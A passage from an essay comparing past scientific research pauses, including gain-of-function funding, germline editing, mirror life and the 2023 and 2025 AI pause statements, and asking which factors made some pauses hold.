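The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such projects one by one. Critics complained that officials sent very few projects for review. The Biden administration announced broader rules in May 2024. A year later, just as they were about to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Twelve years after the first pause, the government was still revising its definition of dangerous research. In July 2026 it added the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal money may not support, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

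### Edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any children inherit the change. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make a baby this way until the technique was safe enough and had broad public support. Most scientists in the field seemed to agree, but nobody had said how safe it had to be or who would judge.

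In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He knew about the 2015 declaration and argued that his work met the conditions scientists had discussed. Several American researchers had known of his plans. Some advised him against them, but none warned the public. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

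In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on using germline editing to make babies. Each country would ban the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. It could then allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted others for about two years and explained its decision. Governments never adopted the plan together, though many already had laws against the practice.

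He Jiankui's case shows that a general consensus achieves little when one person can break it. Editing the embryos didn't take a large laboratory or much money, and fertility treatment is a business, so companies have a commercial motive to pursue it. Since 2025 several American start-ups have said they want to develop embryo editing, although US law prevents regulators from considering a trial.

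### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and antibiotics might not work against it. If it escaped, it could cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants.

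Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, and the usual estimate is that it will take another 10 to 30 years. Scientists first warned of the danger in 1992, but funders kept treating mirror cells as an interesting challenge. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project that aimed to build them (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for such work. They published a 299-page technical report to support the recommendation. Some of them had once hoped to make mirror life themselves, which made their warning more credible. But Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete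 poorly and were unlikely to survive well.

The response has been quick compared with the other cases. Some people working on the problem wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders have ruled out supporting it. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised in March 2026 that international safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The US funding ban followed in July. But there is no binding worldwide ban, and many of the funding rules don't cover private money.

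Mirror life is an easier problem than AI because there is little to gain from creating it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. Its danger, θ, is above 1 on the scale used for slowdowns, so each country does best to hold back whatever the others do. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Hardly any government would accept the same advice about frontier AI.

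The disagreements begin with research that is useful in itself but comes a step before mirror life. Scientists already make single mirror molecules for drugs that last longer in the body. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make these molecules much easier to produce but would also bring mirror life closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the 38 authors, can imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are safely contained. The current restraint has not yet been tested by such a promise.

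Many of the people RAND's Sana Zakaria has consulted think it is too early for rules on mirror life. She asks what signs would show that it was no longer too early. Nobody has settled that question, and AI developers' promises to slow down at some point also don't specify what signs would show that the time had come.

### Two letters about AI

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It called on governments to impose a pause if companies couldn't arrange one quickly.

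More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company, xAI, the month it appeared. No laboratory adopted the pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

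The danger from AI was at least as uncertain as the danger from recombinant DNA in 1974, and far fewer organisations had to stop. But most signers of the AI letter had no large training run to give up. When Berg's group or the flu researchers signed, the others learned with each signature that one more laboratory had stopped, whereas Google could learn nothing about what OpenAI would do from a professor's signature on the AI letter.

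In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. Soon after publication, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. In a poll released at the same time as the statement, about two thirds of American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until it was proven safe.

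Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it, arguing that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. A year later, no government with a leading AI company had adopted the ban, and the chief executives who would have had to comply had not signed the statement. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, came closer to the earlier scientific letters because AI company employees signed it, but it didn't ask them to stop anything.

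### Why some pauses held

| Case | Who had to stop | Shared funder or journals | Stated end or review | Commercial value at the time | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, spring 1939 | A few groups in four countries | Journals, not yet tested | "Until further notice" | Some, from hopes of nuclear power | No, the French published |
| Fission papers, from June 1940 | American laboratories | Journals | Later publication with the original date | Little | Yes, until official secrecy took over |
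| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Any laboratory with the technique | Public funders | Meeting in early 1975 | Little, but growing | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | About 40 researchers and their teams | Mostly public funders | 60 days, then open-ended | Little | Yes |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | About 20 projects | US government | Policy review | Little | Yes, for federal money |
| Germline editing, 2015–18 | Any well-equipped laboratory or clinic | None | Until safe enough and publicly supported, with no judge named | Some | No, He Jiankui defected |
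| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few groups | Several funders | Until evidence shows it is safe | Little | So far |
| AI pause, 2023 | A handful of companies | None | At least six months | Very large | No, it never began |
| Superintelligence ban, 2025 | Companies and governments | None | Scientific consensus and public support | Very large | No, nobody adopted it |

An attempt to pause research can fail even when only a few participants need to agree. Szilard needed only a few groups in 1939, and the 2023 letter needed only a handful of companies, but both attempts failed. A time limit may make people more willing to sign, as it probably did with bird flu, but the 2023 letter had one too.

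Shared funders or journals and low commercial value fit the outcomes better. In every case where the pause held, someone other than the researchers could withhold money or publication, and nobody was losing large profits by waiting. The table can't show which factor mattered more, because the two nearly always occur together.

The table has only nine cases, all of them famous. Scientists have surely made other appeals that everyone ignored and historians never wrote about, so the table probably understates how often pauses fail. The cases also influenced one another, since later scientists had Asilomar in mind when they wrote their own letters. With so few examples, anyone who looks for common features after learning the outcomes will find some. A pause that held was also not necessarily useful. The recombinant DNA moratorium may have prevented no harm, because most of the experiments turned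 out to be safe.

If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for a purely voluntary AI slowdown. AI companies pay for their own research and can release a model without a journal's approval. The suppliers of advanced chips and data centres are the nearest thing they have to a shared funder, since no company can train a frontier model without them. But the NIH lost nothing when it refused a grant, while a chip maker that refused to supply an AI company would lose one of its best customers. Governments would probably have to require chip makers to refuse.
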